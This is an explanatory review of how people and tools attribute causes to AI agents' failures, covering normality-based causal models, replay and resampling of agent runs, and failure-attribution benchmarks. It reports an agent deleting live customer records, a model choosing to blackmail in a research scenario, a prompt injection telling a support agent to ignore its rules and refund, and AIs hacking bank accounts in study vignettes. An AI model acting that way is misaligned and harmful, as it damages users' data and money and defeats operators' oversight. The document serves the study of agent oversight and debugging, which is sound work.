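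In each round, an observer judging an action C imagines either that C happened or that it did not. The more normal C is, the higher the probability, P(C), that the observer imagines it happened.

- If the observer imagines that C did not happen, everything else stays as it really was. C passes if the outcome disappears. The probability of passing is C's *necessity*.
- If the observer imagines that C happened, the other actions may vary, and again the normal ones turn up more often. C passes if the outcome occurs. The probability of passing is C's *sufficiency*.

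The causal strength of C is its overall probability of passing:

causal strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

For the database run, suppose that running the deletion is usual, with a probability of 0.9, because the operator ordered one. Opening the live database is unusual, with a probability of 0.1. Both numbers are invented. The loss needed both actions, so each has a necessity of 1. The sufficiency of each is the probability that the other action happens too:

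deletion command = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

opening the live database = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

When the observer thinks about the unusual action, they usually imagine it not happening, which would have left the records safe. They usually imagine the deletion still happening, but on the right database, where it would have done no harm. The choice of database therefore stands out as the cause.

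The difference between the scores matters more than their exact values. If this agent opened the live database half the time, the choice of database would score 0.95 and the deletion 0.55. The choice of database would still rank first, but the deletion would be much more reasonable to mention.

Under the formula, one action can also lose causal strength because of another. The same deletion would have scored 0.91 instead of 0.19 if opening the live database had been as usual as the deletion. In *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues call this loss "supersession" and the extra strength an action gains by breaking a norm "inflation".

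When either action would have been enough, the result reverses. Removing one action while the other stays in place does not change the outcome, so each action has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Its causal strength therefore equals P(C), which is 0.9 for the usual action and 0.1 for the unusual one. Icard and colleagues derived this reversal, which they call abnormal deflation, from their measure and then found it in two studies. Predicting the result first is better evidence for their model than a good fit to results they already knew. Kirfel and Lagnado's first experiment also favoured the model over a competing account, though their finding about uncertain outcomes suggests that the model does not apply everywhere.

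Harding and colleagues derive the same pattern from a different assumption, that a speaker chooses the cause that would most help a listener who wants to control the outcome. When the outcome needs two events and one of them is rare, hearing about the rare one is more useful because the other is usually present. On this view, people select causes as they do partly because they are used to explaining things to others.

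### When one of the actors is an AI

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments on how people divide causality between a human and an AI system. Participants in the United Kingdom and the United States read about a user and an AI whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated how much each party caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, 50 participants considered a case where the user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to hack the accounts. The AI scored 80 and the user 42. When participants explained their answers, 26% of responses referred to intention or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy (the freedom to choose what to do), and 18% to broken norms. The next two experiments varied who chose the goal and the method, and then swapped the human's and the AI's roles.

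| Story | Human as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells a human to make money by hacking, and the human does | 83 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and a human chooses to hack | 92 | about 26 |

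Participants rated whoever chose the harmful method as a strong cause, whether human or AI. When one party gave explicit orders to hack and the other carried them out, they rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whether the human gave the orders or followed them. In earlier work by Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, both parties were human and people generally saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants regarded the AI as less able to refuse. More freedom did not always raise the AI's rating, since letting it choose the goal as well as the method made no significant difference.

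The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer as highly causal, and adding the developer lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's.

In the fifth, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the tool scored 78, the language model 69, and the user 25. The user scored 51 when another group read about the same request made to a single AI system. Describing the same machinery as two actors instead of one can therefore change who seems responsible.

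All five experiments used versions of one story, which told participants who had chosen what. People who ask a real agent what happened often depend on the agent for that information.

### Purposes for a car

People also explain what machines do by attributing purposes to them. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animated clips of traffic. Half read that the blue car was self-driving, while the others read only that it was a car. For each clip, participants described what the car did, why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

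Even when asked only for a description, participants mentioned a purpose in 38% of their answers, such as that the car waited to let pedestrians cross. Raters slightly preferred answers about goals and influences to answers about what would have made the car act differently. The best predictor of high ratings for both quality and trust was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions.

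Earlier studies, which used very simple systems, found that people prefer counterfactual explanations, such as that a person would have been under the legal limit if they had drunk three units of alcohol instead of five. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car is complex enough for people to treat it as something with goals.

They found no difference in the ratings, or in how much purpose raters saw, between explanations written about a self-driving car and those written about an ordinary one. This shows that people write equally purposeful explanations for both kinds of driver. But the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the comparison doesn't show whether raters would judge the same explanation in the same way if they believed a human was driving.

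### Do language models select causes as people do?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of who caused what, so they might pick up human habits of causal selection. In *MoCa*, an early test of this, Nie and colleagues gave models the same 144 stories and sorted the human answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". GPT-4 did best, agreeing with people on 43.1% of stories. A model that always answered "no" would have scored about 35%.

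The models differed from people in how much weight they gave each factor, and did not simply misread the stories. In a small sample of GPT-4's disagreements with people, none of its explanations contradicted the facts of the story. One of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models gave abnormal events more weight than people did. That model and ChatGPT also gave more weight to unusual events than to events that broke a rule, while people and GPT-4 did the reverse.

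Those models are now several generations old. Zhang and colleagues built a larger test of 1,093 stories, most of them older stories that GPT-4o rewrote with new characters and settings. Without help, the models they tested agreed with the human label on 55% to 65% of stories. Always answering "yes" would have scored 53.8%. Models designed to reason at length did worst, with DeepSeek-R1 at 57.1% and QwQ-32B at 55.0%.

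However, four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged only 65.75% accuracy. Each label is the majority's "yes" or "no", so if people split 51 to 49 on a story, nearly half of them would be marked wrong. The best unaided models agreed with the majority about as often as a single person did.

Zhang and colleagues also broke the task into steps. The model first identified the events, then judged whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm and whether it was intended. Fixed rules based on the psychological findings combined those judgements into an answer. This raised GPT-4's score from 63.8% to 71.8%. The comparison slightly favours this method, because the researchers had used the same rules to check the labels of the rewritten stories. But GPT-4 also improved on the causal questions in the original collection, from 62.5% to 74.6%. So a model may be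 able to identify the factors that matter to people without combining them as people would.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares models and people on a related task, judging probabilities when two independent causes can produce the same effect. People tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely, but most of the models did not make this mistake. When the effect had occurred and one cause was known to be present, the models also lowered their estimate of the other cause more than people, who lowered it only slightly. The models differed from people on this task partly because they were more consistent.

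The most recent large test concerns responsibility and blame rather than causal selection. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models to rate characters on a four-level scale from "no" to "high". Grok-4.3 came closest to the human ratings, matching them exactly on 58.0% of questions. Disagreement among people is less likely to explain the mismatches here, because the researchers kept only the questions on which two psychology experts had independently given the same answer, though two experts may not represent ordinary people.

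Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect features of a story from the numbers that five smaller models compute as they process the text. The classifiers most easily detected whether a character acted intentionally and whether the character had a duty to prevent the harm. When the researchers altered the numbers to strengthen or weaken either feature, the models' judgements of responsibility and blame tended to move in the direction expected from human psychology. These models therefore seem to use some of the same considerations as people, though their final ratings often differ from people's.

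These studies test models on stories that are about other people and state every relevant fact. Doing well on them would show that a model can choose the cause a person would choose, but not that it can identify what caused its own behaviour.

### Why a natural explanation can still be wrong

The two abilities are easy to confuse, because listeners can judge an explanation only by their own sense of what a good one sounds like. For example, the researchers designed the animations in the driving clips themselves, so there was no driver, human or machine, whose reasoning an explanation could match. Raters still gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians crossing the street."

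The PocketOS agent's statement that it had guessed instead of verifying is also the kind of explanation people like to hear. In it, the agent that carried out the deletion says it broke a rule. The explanation would have sounded just as natural even if checking could not have prevented the deletion.

A faithful explanation can sound like an excuse. Suppose the agent in the database run opened the live database only because the settings file listed it first, and would have opened the test database if the two lines had been swapped. "It was first in the list" mentions no goal or broken rule, and an annoyed operator might well prefer "I failed to confirm which database you meant". Both statements could be true, but only the first explains why the agent opened the wrong database.

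## How can it be established which action caused an agent's outcome?

An operator can test whether the agent opened the live database because the settings file listed it first. They return the agent to the moment it read the file, swap the lines for the live and test databases, and let it continue. If it now usually opens the test database, the order mattered.

In replay, a tester restores an agent to an earlier step and runs it forward again, with or without changing something first. In the form called resampling, the tester changes nothing and lets the same agent make its decision at that step again.

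Replay comes nearest to establishing what caused an agent's outcome, because the tester runs the counterfactual instead of imagining it. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes such interventions as the closest approximation to what a single step contributed. They are still approximate because a replayed run usually differs from the original in more ways than the tester intended.

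### Letting the agent decide again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that treats an agent's run as a structural causal model. Each action is a random draw that depends on everything the agent has been shown so far. The user supplies a function that scores the final outcome from 0 to 1. For the database run, it could return 1 if customer records are missing and 0 otherwise.

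The tester can intervene at any step in five ways:

- draw the action again from the same model (resampling);
- force a particular action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the earlier messages that the model sees;
- switch to a different model from that step on.

After any of these interventions, the agent makes all its later decisions itself. Swapping the lines in the settings file is an example of the third kind.

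A single replay proves little, because the agent's decisions are partly random. Shah's tool therefore reruns the agent many times from the same step and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with confidence intervals for this proportion and for its difference from the original run.

Resampling from an early step can make that step appear to have a large effect even when it is irrelevant, because the new run also makes every later random decision again, including the one that mattered. Shah addresses this with a point-of-commitment rule, which identifies the cause as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, since resampling from later steps no longer rescues the run.

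In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The tool identifies the decision as the cause, rather than the command that issued the refund.

Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, small artificial systems with a known right answer. In one model with three steps, the middle step determined the outcome, and the method correctly identified that step. This is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real language models.

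### The database run in numbers

Suppose a tester restores the database agent to each of its first four steps and resamples 20 times from each. The counts below are invented, and the intervals are Wilson intervals, as in Shah's tool.

| Restart at | Runs in which customer records were lost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: read the settings file | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| Step 2: choose a database | 7 of 20 | 18% to 57% |
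| Step 3: count the matching records | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| Step 4: run the deletion | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |

The outcome is committed at step 2, the last step at which deciding again can still change it. From step 3 on, the live database is already open and every run ends in a loss. Restarting at step 1 saved the records most often, but this doesn't make step 1 the cause. The difference between 6 and 7 losses is well within chance, and if the agent reads the same file each time, restarting there helps only because the agent then chooses a database again.

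If the tester then returns to step 4 and forces the agent to stop without deleting anything, the customer records survive in all 20 runs, because nothing else would have removed them. Resampling step 4 did not change the outcome because an agent that has been told to delete records, and has a database open, deletes them every time.

Withholding an action is the but-for test, which shows whether the outcome would have happened without that action, whereas resampling shows whether this agent might have acted differently at that point.

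The agent reported that "the deletion command removed customer records". This report names the wrong step if we judge causes by resampling, but if we judge them by withholding, it names a real cause and leaves out another. Anyone who calls the report unfaithful therefore needs to say which counterfactual they are using.

Resampling also gives the same result for the deletion as for the harmless count at step 3. Withholding each action distinguishes them, because the records are still lost if the agent skips the count.

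*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) explains why resampling cannot detect the influence of a step like the deletion. If an agent always makes the same decision at a step, resampling never changes the action, so the measured effect is zero however important the action was. Mahale recommends reading every zero alongside the change rate, which is how often resampling produced a different action. If the change rate is also zero, the test has not measured the action's influence.

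### When steps cause a failure only together

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Testing one step at a time is then misleading, because correcting either mistake while leaving the other in place prevents the failure, so each step seems fully responsible.

Shah's tool divides responsibility for the failure among the steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a total among the players who produced it. The tester begins with every step decided afresh, then sets the steps back to their original actions one by one and records how much each adds to the probability of failure. A step's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders of restoring the steps.

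In Shah's synthetic test, a run fails only if the first two of its three steps both go wrong. The paper gives the correct total as 1 − q² = 0.91. This implies that q is 0.3, which is presumably the chance that each step goes wrong when the agent decides it afresh. The probabilities of failure are then:

neither step fixed = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

one step fixed = 0.3

both steps fixed = 1

Fixing the first step adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the tester has not yet fixed the second, and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the tester has. The average is 0.455, and the same calculation gives 0.455 for the second step. Shah's tool, which estimates these values from random samples, gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant third one, for a total of 0.909. Crediting each step with the 0.7 it adds when the other is already fixed would give a total of 1.4, which counts part of the failure twice.

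The Shapley value does not show whether correcting one step would be enough to prevent a failure. Suppose a run contains two mistakes, each in a different step, and deciding either step again would always avoid its mistake. If the failure needs both mistakes, correcting one step is enough, and each step scores 0.5. If either mistake can cause the failure alone, as when two sub-agents delete the same records, both steps must be corrected, but each still scores 0.5. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases, because each step scores 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

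The Shapley value also has the limits of the intervention used to compute it. In the database run, Shah's version would assign the deletion command a value of zero, because the agent deletes the records every time it decides again.

The calculation takes much more computation as runs get longer, because each additional step doubles the number of combinations. Shah's tool therefore samples random orders until it has used up a fixed budget.

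### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better action would have turned a failure into a success. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes up to three corrected versions, changing as little as possible. The method substitutes each correction and recomputes the later steps. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

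Bonagiri and colleagues tried this on more than 3,000 problems in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical research. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

Much of this figure depends on a language model's predictions of whether a repair would work. According to the main text, they executed the repaired runs only for the programming problems and relied on predictions for the rest, though an appendix also lists arithmetic among the executed tasks. They checked 30 predicted repairs by hand on each of the two web-based benchmarks and confirmed about 91% and 86% of them.

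A more serious problem is that the model writing the corrections could see the right answer, although it was told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions where the reported rate was only 21.9%, so some corrections may have worked by supplying the answer rather than by fixing a mistake in the original step.

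A replay can also succeed because the agent got another chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. To test a correction, they restore the run to the chosen step, substitute the new action and let the agent continue five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action, and they subtract its success rate from the correction's.

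Canale and Soulis selected 62 runs with persistent failures, since the agents failed the tasks repeatedly and rarely recovered when restarted at the first irreversible action. But in placebo restarts, which began at random steps and corrected nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a tester would credit those recoveries to the correction.

Even a repair that beats the placebo does not show that the repaired action was the only cause. In one 44-step run, an agent handling a claim for late deliveries sent the customer an inadequate email. Several rewritten emails at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email. Looking up a particular order at step 34 led to success in three of five, compared with none for the original action. Canale and Soulis note that a good place to repair a run need not be where it first went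 wrong.

The same is true of the database run. At step 3, a tester could replace the count with a command that opens the test database. This would save the customer records, even though nothing was wrong with the count.

Researchers often look for the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. In the database run, this is step 2 if "correction" means fixing a mistake. But if a tester may rewrite any step, rewriting step 1 could also prevent the loss. So researchers need to state which changes they allow.

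### Total and direct effects

An action can affect an outcome directly or by changing what the agent does later. The total effect includes both. To isolate the direct effect, a tester changes one action and keeps all the later actions the same.

Mahale uses a small artificial model to show how much the choice of measure matters. It has four steps, each with the value 0 or 1:

1. A coin toss that affects nothing.
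2. A coin toss that represents looking up some information.
3. Another coin toss that affects nothing.
4. A tool call that copies step 2 with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the values at steps 2 and 4. In the run that Mahale analyses, both values were 1, so the outcome was 1.

If the tester resamples step 1 and lets every later step vary, the average outcome falls to 0.5. Resampling step 2 has the same effect. Because restarting at step 1 also repeats step 2, no threshold can separate step 1, which is irrelevant, from step 2, which is important.

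Mahale instead reuses the original run's random draws for all the later steps. Changing step 1 then has no effect, while changing step 2 still lowers the average outcome by 0.5, half of it directly and half through the tool call.

In all 60 simulated runs, Shah's point-of-commitment rule picked the tool call. The measure with reused draws attributed the largest effect to step 2 in 52 of them. Mahale does not conclude that Shah's rule is wrong. The rule finds the point where the outcome became inevitable, whereas the measure with reused draws finds the step whose own action made the difference.

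Reusing the random draws can also miss an action's influence, so a total effect of zero does not prove that the action did nothing. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of step 2, and their influences on the outcome cancel exactly. Step 2 then has a total effect of zero, even though it directly affects the outcome.

A different problem with direct effects is that the later actions may no longer make sense once an earlier one is changed. Suppose the deletion command in the database run contains the address of the live database. To measure the direct effect of step 2, the tester would make the agent open the test database and then send the original command to the live one. The records would still be lost, so the choice of database would seem to have no direct effect. But an agent that had opened the test database would be unlikely to send that command. In Mahale's model,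 after a change to step 2, the agent would make the tool call that is held fixed only one time in ten.

Reusing random draws is also harder with a language model. Once two runs contain different text, the model assigns different probabilities to the next token, so the same draw may select a different token. Mahale calculates that if 18% of the probability has shifted between tokens, no method can make the two runs agree on the next token more than 82% of the time. The runs can therefore diverge quickly over a long action.

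A replayed run can diverge from the original almost immediately. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that use websites, in which the researchers made the agent's first chosen action unavailable. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only about a quarter of the time, and the pages it reached in the two runs shared only about half their words. When runs diverge this much, steps with the same number no longer correspond.

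One way to avoid this is to compare only the next decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits the model's input and samples its next action several times with and without the edit. This takes less computation than running the whole task again and is easier to interpret. However, it shows only what influenced the decision, not whether the decision affected the outcome.

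### Changes the agent would not make itself

A tester can force any action or insert any text, but an agent may react oddly to something it would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail a man over an affair. They inserted sentences into the model's chain of thought that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or thoughts about the consequences.

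Sentences that the researchers wrote, or took from other models or from the same model in a different context, had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit their reasoning. The researchers then sampled possible next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

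A hand-written change that has no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the factor it changes doesn't matter. For example, the database agent might ignore the thought "I should check the address" when a tester inserts it into its reasoning, but the same thought might have changed its behaviour if the agent had produced it on its own.

Removing something can also fail as a test of its effect, because the model may produce it again later. Macar and colleagues first measured each sentence's importance by resampling from the point where it appeared, and all types of sentence looked about equally important. They then counted only the runs in which the removed idea never came back, and sentences that formed a plan looked more important than the rest.

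An agent may also repeat an action that the tester has blocked. Suppose the tester blocks the database agent's deletion command once and the agent sends it again. The records are still lost, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the deletion made no difference. To withhold an action properly, the tester must also block later attempts to do the same thing.

### Restoring the same situation

A replay is informative only if it returns the agent to the earlier situation. The agent's messages are easy to restore, but the effects of its actions may not be. An operator can't unsend an email, and replaying a payment sends the money again. Shah used simulated tools and left real tools with side effects for later work. To replay the database run safely, an operator would need copies of both databases from before the deletion.

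A copy that looks faithful can still be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of 24 situations in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored each snapshot and compared what happened next with the live run. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

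The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones. Yet the restored run diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

The random-number generator caused the divergence. A computer usually produces random numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshots did not record the program's position in that sequence. The restored run began at the start of the sequence while the live run was already partway through, so different tool calls failed. When the researchers also restored the position, none of the 24 runs diverged.

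Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each snapshot began at the same wrong position and therefore agreed in all 24 situations. Checking the final result would not have revealed it either, since the script retried failed calls until they worked and the final grade never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change a language model's behavior, though a model that receives an unexpected error may well try something else.

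Whether a replay counts as accurate also depends on what the tester compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed text, database changes and final verdict. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

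Most of this gap came from printed expiry times for login tokens. The two methods reproduced 66 and 70 runs when the printed text was ignored. But ignoring the text is safe only when the code is fixed in advance, because a live agent would read the text and might react to it.

Passing all three checks did not guarantee that two reconstructions would behave the same way afterward, either. In one case, two reconstructions passed every check and had identical database contents, but when Liu and Lu gave both the same command to send a password reset code, the databases ended up different. This again happened because the reconstructions were at different positions in the random sequence.

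Language models add another source of variation. Companies that run models for customers process many requests together, and small numerical differences can change the output even when the model is set to always choose the most probable token. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt under that setting produced 80 different responses. However, Shah observed that a model running locally with a fixed seed, on one request at a time, gave exactly the same output when replayed.

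### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should run a test to support the claim. The test should continue the same agent from the same saved situation, changing only the supposed cause in its history. A researcher could instead estimate causes with a method that others have validated against such tests.

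They also want each test to come with a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which a restored run agrees with a reference run when nobody has changed the history. The required rate should be set in advance. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt by repeating all the earlier actions. The rebuilt runs matched the live run in all 24 of their situations.

The certificate needed depends on the claim. A claim about exactly what would have happened in one run needs an exact replay, but for a claim about how often something happens, it is enough to show over many repetitions that restored and live runs behave alike on average. Exact replay may not be possible for models that a company hosts. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of their four comparisons matched.

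The distinction between total and direct effects also matters when a tester edits the history. If the tester tells the database agent that it opened the test database while the live one is still open, the tester measures the effect of what the agent has been told, in a situation that would not normally arise. To measure the total effect of choosing the live database, the tester has to restart from before the choice.

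No method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reports such a certificate. They consider Causal Agent Replay the closest to their standard, but object that Shah gives no figure for how accurately it replays a run. Their own experiment doesn't meet the standard either, since it involved no language model. ReplayRCA, which they don't discuss, comes close in one respect, because before each intervention it repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte.

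Few studies restore a situation from the middle of a run and have the same agent continue from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, working from summaries. One model identified a single paper that used this method, and the other identified three. More commonly, a person or a model reads the finished record and names the step that seems responsible.

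## How well can an observer find the decisive action by reading the record?

In failure attribution, an observer reads the record of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The observer is usually a language model, called a judge. Many of the runs come from multi-agent systems, where several agents take turns on one task, so the judge has to name the responsible agent as well as the decisive step. Researchers score the two answers separately. If a web-browsing agent caused the failure and the judge picks the wrong one of its twenty actions, the judge gets the agent right but the step wrong.

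### Where the right answers come from

Annotators for Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that established the task, read 184 failure logs and marked the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 220 failed runs of three agent systems. They first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They then settled the uncertain cases together.

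The two benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the decisive step is the failed check. Suppose that in the database run a second agent had to approve the address before any deletion, and it approved the live database. Chen and colleagues would label the approval as the decisive step, but under the Who&When rule it would still be the original choice of database. A judge that understood the run perfectly could therefore still get no credit on one of the benchmarks.

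*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have no single right answer, and that benchmarks that assume one have made judges look less accurate than they are. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, have several acceptable answers.

*Who&When Pro* creates its 12,326 failed runs from successful ones, so it doesn't need people to find the mistake. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, adds an instruction that makes the agent err there, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the injected error turned success into failure. *AgenTracer* also produces labels by replay and fault injection. Labels made this way come from testing an error's effect on the outcome, but if each altered run happened only once, some of the failures may be due to chance.

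### Scores since 2025

The first results were poor. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports that the best method in the original Who&When study, which used logs from 127 multi-agent systems, found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Recent models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on part of Who&When. The table shows some of the best results, along with the average Chen and colleagues obtained on their benchmark, TraceElephant.

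| Runs | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 study | Best original method | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, short logs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, full records | An agent that searches the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |

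The differences between the top models mean little. The percentages for Who&When are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one log on the long set. The logs have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the weakest of five commercial models found the decisive step about twice as often as the best of seven small open models, on both short and long logs. They conclude that larger models are not consistently better at this task, which is true among the small models but doesn't account for this gap.

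Judges also need to see what each agent saw. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they were responding to. Chen and colleagues estimate that this missing context makes at least 21% of the dataset's failures impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the agents' inputs and the system description from their own records, judges' accuracy at identifying the decisive step fell from 30% to 17%, and their accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspicious steps raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

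The judge in these tests was also given the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy on the full records was 26.1%. An operator who asks why a run failed may not know the answer.

### Good scores for the wrong reason

A judge can find the labelled step without understanding the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed this with runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text game about finding and placing objects. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step recorded that the book was not there. A simple classifier found the error in all 311 runs without comparing steps, which should be necessary to notice such a mistake. It scored each step separately, using only the words in it. In a second system, the same kind of classifier used the agent's written reasoning to find 95.2% of the errors.

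GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% of the errors in the text game. Smaller models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels found at least 99.7%, but they had learned the shortcut of looking for where the agent's written reasoning stopped. In 310 of the 311 runs, it stopped at the injected error, because the resumed steps contained no reasoning. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to those steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

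Results on injected errors may therefore not predict results on ordinary failures well. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 injected and 55 natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one step at a time both scored 50.3% overall. On injected failures, the classifier scored 65.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%. On natural failures, GPT-4.1 scored 54.5% and the classifier scored 20.0%. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since every coding failure in the set was injected.

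### Why steps are harder to find than agents

Each run has more steps than agents to choose from. In the short Who&When logs, an average run has 3.6 agents and 8.7 steps. In the long ones, the average is 5.7 agents, and half the runs have 32 steps or more, up to 130. A judge can also often work out the agent from its role. If a web search went wrong, the judge can suspect the web-browsing agent without knowing which of its searches was the bad one.

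In Magentic-One, one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. They suggest that a bad plan often looks reasonable until it causes a failure. The other two systems showed no such difference between early and late steps.

A judge that looks for the most obviously faulty step will tend to pick one that is too late. For example, if an agent clicks the wrong link and then spends many steps trying to recover, each failed attempt looks more like an error than the click did. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem downstream contamination.

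Their method, SOAP, tries to correct for this without learning from labelled steps. A language model reads the run and represents each step as a list of numbers. SOAP compares these with the numbers for steps in other failed runs. Most of those steps are ordinary, so a step that doesn't fit the usual patterns gets a high error score. SOAP then measures how strongly the model draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one, and uses this to pass some of the later step's score back to the earlier steps.

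With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, SOAP found 47.6% of decisive steps in the short Who&When logs and 34.5% in the long ones. Without passing scores back, it would have found 39.2% and 33.3%, so this step helped much more in the short logs. This way of tracing downstream contamination probably works less well in long runs, since contamination seems unlikely to matter less there. The researchers also used a separate set of labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, so the method is not entirely free of labels.

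### What the judging models compute

A judge that names the wrong step may still have picked up signs of the right one that did not affect its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for such signs in the seven small models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize the decisive step from the numbers a model computes as it reads the log.

For all seven models, on both short and long logs, the probe found the decisive step more often than the model itself did with any of three ways of asking. Qwen 7B, the largest model, named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

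They then tried to close the gap by changing how the model produces its answer. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of the text it draws on. The researchers used labelled logs to identify "locator" heads, whose attention fell most often on the decisive step, and "writer" heads, which contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. On a new log, they took a vote among the locator heads and fed the winning step number into the writer heads. Qwen 7B then identified the right step in 30.2% of short logs but only 10.7% of long ones. The method, which they call grafting, improved step accuracy in all seven models.

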